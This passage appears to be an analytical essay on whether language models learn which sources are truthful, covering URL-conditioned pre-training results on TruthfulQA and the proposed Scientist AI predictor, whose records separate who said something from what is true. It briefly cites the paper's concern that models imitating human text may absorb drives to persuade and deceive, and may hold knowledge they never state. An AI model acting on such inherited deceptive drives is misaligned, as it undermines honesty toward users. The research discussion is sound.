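Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested real source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the address of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. The loss covered only the text, so the model never had to predict the address. The last 10% of training used plain text so that the model would also work without addresses.

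A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens in this way. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Replacing every address with a random string gave the same average. A random string doesn't indicate a source's reputation, so the benefit must have come from showing the model which documents belong together, much as the random tags did in the alias experiment. Labels that contained only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less.

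Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or it may organise what it learns better without learning anything about the quality of the sources. They have no evidence that shows which explanation is correct, and only the first would be relevant to whether models learn which sources are reliable.

Later studies found limits to the method. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), fine-grained labels sped up training, but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Adding a quality score alongside the web address gave no further benefit, although such a score would seem to be what a model needs to judge a source.

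Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes networks trained on strings from artificial grammars, with and without labels for each string's hidden properties. The labels made the networks worse at inferring those properties from a short stretch of text. This matters because the speaker claim is about inferring an unstated source, and most text that a model processes in use has no label. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they kept the addresses until the end of training. Tested without addresses, that model averaged only 50.3, well below the ordinary one.

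### Whether labels made models more truthful

Most of these results are about how quickly a model learns, and strings from an artificial grammar can't be true or false. But one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used was TruthfulQA. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores for models trained on three collections of web text. One of these, DCLM, is a filtered version of another, RefinedWeb.

| Parameters and training text | Ordinary training | Training with addresses |
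|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

All three gains occurred at one model size, and the scores fell at the other sizes. Each figure comes from a single training run. The largest gain is on C4, the collection that produced the weakest models overall. That would make sense if labels help most when good and bad text are mixed together, but one run is not enough to show that they do.

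A higher TruthfulQA score is also hard to interpret because weak models did well. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training and 35.2 at the end, while its average on all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. The model that had addresses until the end of training scored 41.0, the highest in the table, although it was much worse overall. The GPT-3 models showed the same pattern. A model could therefore gain three points by learning fewer misconceptions rather than by learning to discount the sources that spread them.

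The addresses had a clearer effect when Gao and colleagues put them in front of test questions. The model trained with addresses answered 60.9% of everyday-knowledge questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. On TruthfulQA, the invented address www.factcheckfun.com raised that model's score from 38.5 to 40.1. It also raised the ordinary model's score from 35.2 to 37.1, so a model doesn't need labelled training text to respond to such a cue.

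This comes close to the direct test of the speaker claim, because only the cue to the source changed and the models had no post-training. But part of the gain may come from recognising the format, since trivia sites usually follow a question with a short correct answer. Gao and colleagues also did not test whether a model gives more weight to new claims from a website that has been accurate before. Their method would suit such a test well, because the researchers could plant contradictory claims under two addresses with different records of accuracy and then ask the model about those claims without naming either site.

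### Turning text into claims

With source labels, a model is still trained to predict what the website would write, whether or not it is true. In the experiments on implanted beliefs, even warning models that a document was false did little to stop them from absorbing most of its claims.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to change the aim as well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of a system called Scientist AI. It would take a statement and a context and return the probability that the statement is true, rather than continue text.

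They have two reasons for thinking that imitating text is not enough. The first is that people write to persuade, deceive and protect themselves, and a model that learns to continue their text may pick up the same drives. The second is that most text shows only that somebody made a claim. Predicting such text gives a model no direct practice in estimating whether an unverified claim is true, because no token in the text is designed to depend on that estimate.

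Each record in Scientist AI's training data is either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act states that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. A factual observation states something about the world directly. In the data, only measured values, program outputs and proven statements take this form. Hypotheses use the same syntax, so the model can be asked about "Compound C is toxic" even if that statement isn't in the data.

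One of the paper's examples is a false claim from a flat-earth website that things fall because the ground rises to meet them: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". An ordinary language model would train on this sentence unchanged. Scientist AI's data would instead contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025.

A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that might have led to the record. It must include the claim itself, that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², and may add others, for instance that the society rejects gravity. The predictor, not the Explainer, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Training adjusts these estimates too, because they are used to predict the record.

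For an ideal reasoner, each record changes the odds of the claim as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(record | claim true) ÷ P(record | claim false).

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1, and the society would publish the sentence with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it was true. The ratio is then 1, so the FAQ leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the data also includes a measurement, in factual syntax, that objects fall slightly faster at the poles than at the equator. If this has a probability of 0.01 under the society's theory and 0.99 otherwise, the odds fall to 1 to 99, and the claim has a probability of 1%. Thousands of further observations would reduce it much more.

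After training, one can ask the predictor whether the FAQ contained the sentence and whether the sentence is true. It should give a probability close to 1 for the first question and close to 0 for the second. A further layer checks whether releasing an answer would raise the risk of some specified harm, and can withhold the answer. Much of the paper is about this safety check, which is separate from whether the answers are accurate.

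### The argument for accuracy

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. If *P*₀ is the model's starting distribution over possible worlds and *D* is the whole set of records, the right answer to a question about *y* in context *x* is

*P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor accurate if it comes close to this posterior, interprets statements as intended, and seldom gives a confident answer where the posterior is uncertain. It fails the last condition on a question if, for a tolerance ρ, it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or makes the matching mistake near zero. With ρ = 0.1, it would fail by answering 0.96 when the posterior was 0.85.

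Every such failure is a gap of more than ρ/2 between the predictor and the posterior, so these failures become vanishingly rare if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask it. The proof is correct, but the difficulty is in the assumption of convergence.

The paper acknowledges that a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still be wrong about the world. For the posterior to approach the truth, the starting distribution must include a correct causal model of the world, and the data must eventually reveal everything about the world that observation could. Nobody knows whether a collection of web text and scientific data would meet the second condition on a subject such as diet.

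The truth claim depends most on the assumption that the best explanations of what people write will usually include facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs generally have causes in the world, so one fact can account for many documents. If a compound is toxic, its toxicity explains the laboratory report, the product recall and the patients' complaints. A model that represented only who tends to say what would have to account for each separately. A shared list of correct answers gave the same saving in the example with ten independent sources.

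It has the same limit when all the documents go back to one source, as with the medieval chronicler. A causal model can in principle represent such copying, and the dates attached to each claim would help, but training would still do little to make the model get the underlying fact right.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

A factual observation enters the data as true, so its posterior probability is 1 and no later evidence can lower it. It therefore matters a great deal who decides which statements are entered as factual observations.

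Bengio and colleagues treat everything as a communication act unless it is a measurement, a computation or a proof, but they also allow the designers to give some scientific statements factual form. Their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from centuries of observations, not a direct measurement. A designer in 1400 with the same discretion would have entered as fact that the Sun orbits the Earth. Elsewhere, the paper treats scientific theories as claims, so that the predictor does not have to treat the consensus as true. The two passages are consistent only if the designers use their discretion very sparingly.

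Even measurements are hard to classify, because most reach a data set through a publication. "We measured a melting point of 80 °C" is a report by people who may have made a mistake or cheated. If the system classifies such reports as claims, few facts remain beyond raw instrument readings, program output and proofs. Classifying the reported values as facts means assigning them a probability of 1, even when they are mistaken or fraudulent. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend quality checks, with more abstention where the data are doubtful. They specify what the sorting step must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

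These recorded facts serve as a partial oracle for truth. Some require hardly any human judgement, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof, but the designers need a good deal of judgement to choose the scientific statements. Because Scientist AI uses these facts, its success would provide little evidence about what a model learns from plain next-token prediction. This is not an objection to Scientist AI as an engineering plan, and the paper doesn't claim that text alone is enough.

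The oracle prevents true and false from being swapped, at least for the values it covers. A source that reported 90 of 100 measured values correctly can no longer be mistaken for one that is wrong 90% of the time. Whether this settles anything about unmeasured subjects depends on whether the source is similarly reliable on them.

Suppose three independent sources are each right 90% of the time where measurements exist, and all three make the same claim about a subject that nobody has measured. Starting from even odds, a model that extends their record to the new subject would put the odds that the claim is true at 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If a popular misconception makes each source right only 30% of the time on this subject, the probability should be about 7%. An ideal posterior that included this possibility would be lower than 99.9%, by an amount that depends on the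 model's starting assumptions about shared mistakes, because the text on that subject can't reveal them.

### From proofs and measurements to contested claims

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the predictor might never learn to use factual syntax properly there. Their main reply is that whenever the Explainer explains a record of someone claiming something, it must include whether the claim is true. The predictor would then practise estimating truth on every subject, including those without measurements. They add that the claim in the record and the hypothesis about the world use the same words, and that the predictor should generalise better because language builds sentences from familiar parts. They describe these as premises that need empirical support.

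The requirement guarantees that a variable with the right name exists, but not that it means "true", because training rewards any meaning that helps to predict the records. On a subject known only through text, "what well-informed people believe" may predict the records at least as well as the truth does. For most of the twentieth century, it would have predicted medical writing on ulcers better. This is a new form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, with informed opinion in place of the human judge.

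The paper answers that a variable with a deviant meaning would also have to fit everything else, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements. An unintended meaning that fits all of these should be more complicated to describe than the intended one, so training should disfavour it. This argument is good when measurements bear on the claim but much weaker when only text does, because informed opinion also stays the same in translation and usually respects logic. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, and that a network could hold knowledge that it never expresses in statements.

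The flat-earth sentence is also ambiguous. It is false if it means that a flat disc is rushing through space, but it is true if it means only that the ground accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² relative to an object in free fall, as it does in general relativity. The paper requires the predictor to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty rather than settle confidently on the wrong reading. A cautious answer well above zero might therefore be better here than the negligible probability that Bengio and colleagues expect.

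Moral and aesthetic claims are a different kind of contested claim. "Red is the best color" would enter the data only as something a person said, and "torture is wrong" could be handled the same way. The designers then don't have to decide whether such statements can be true. But the paper's argument then doesn't cover these statements, and the paper offers no guarantee that the system would find moral truths if there are any.

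### Tests that remain to be done

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and leave validation to future work. They argue that the new format loses nothing that ordinary training captures, because one could in principle recover next-token probabilities by asking how likely each continuation is. Although Scientist AI would not start from an existing language model, they suggest that researchers could fine-tune one on records in the new format and compare the two approaches, which would require far fewer resources than building the whole system.

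The paper suggests inspecting the hidden facts that the Explainer proposes, and checking whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates a question. It also suggests comparing answers to pairs of questions that differ only in asking whether a claim is true or whether someone made it. A predictor that gave the same answer to both would clearly have failed. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a predictor that reported informed opinion could also distinguish "the Flat Earth Society says so" from "it is so".

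The most informative proposed test uses subjects that the training data cover mostly through claims. Researchers could make it stricter by removing every measurement on one subject from the data, training on the claims that remain, and comparing the predictor's probabilities with the removed measurements. They would need a subject on which informed opinion was wrong but the remaining records still contained enough evidence to show the error.
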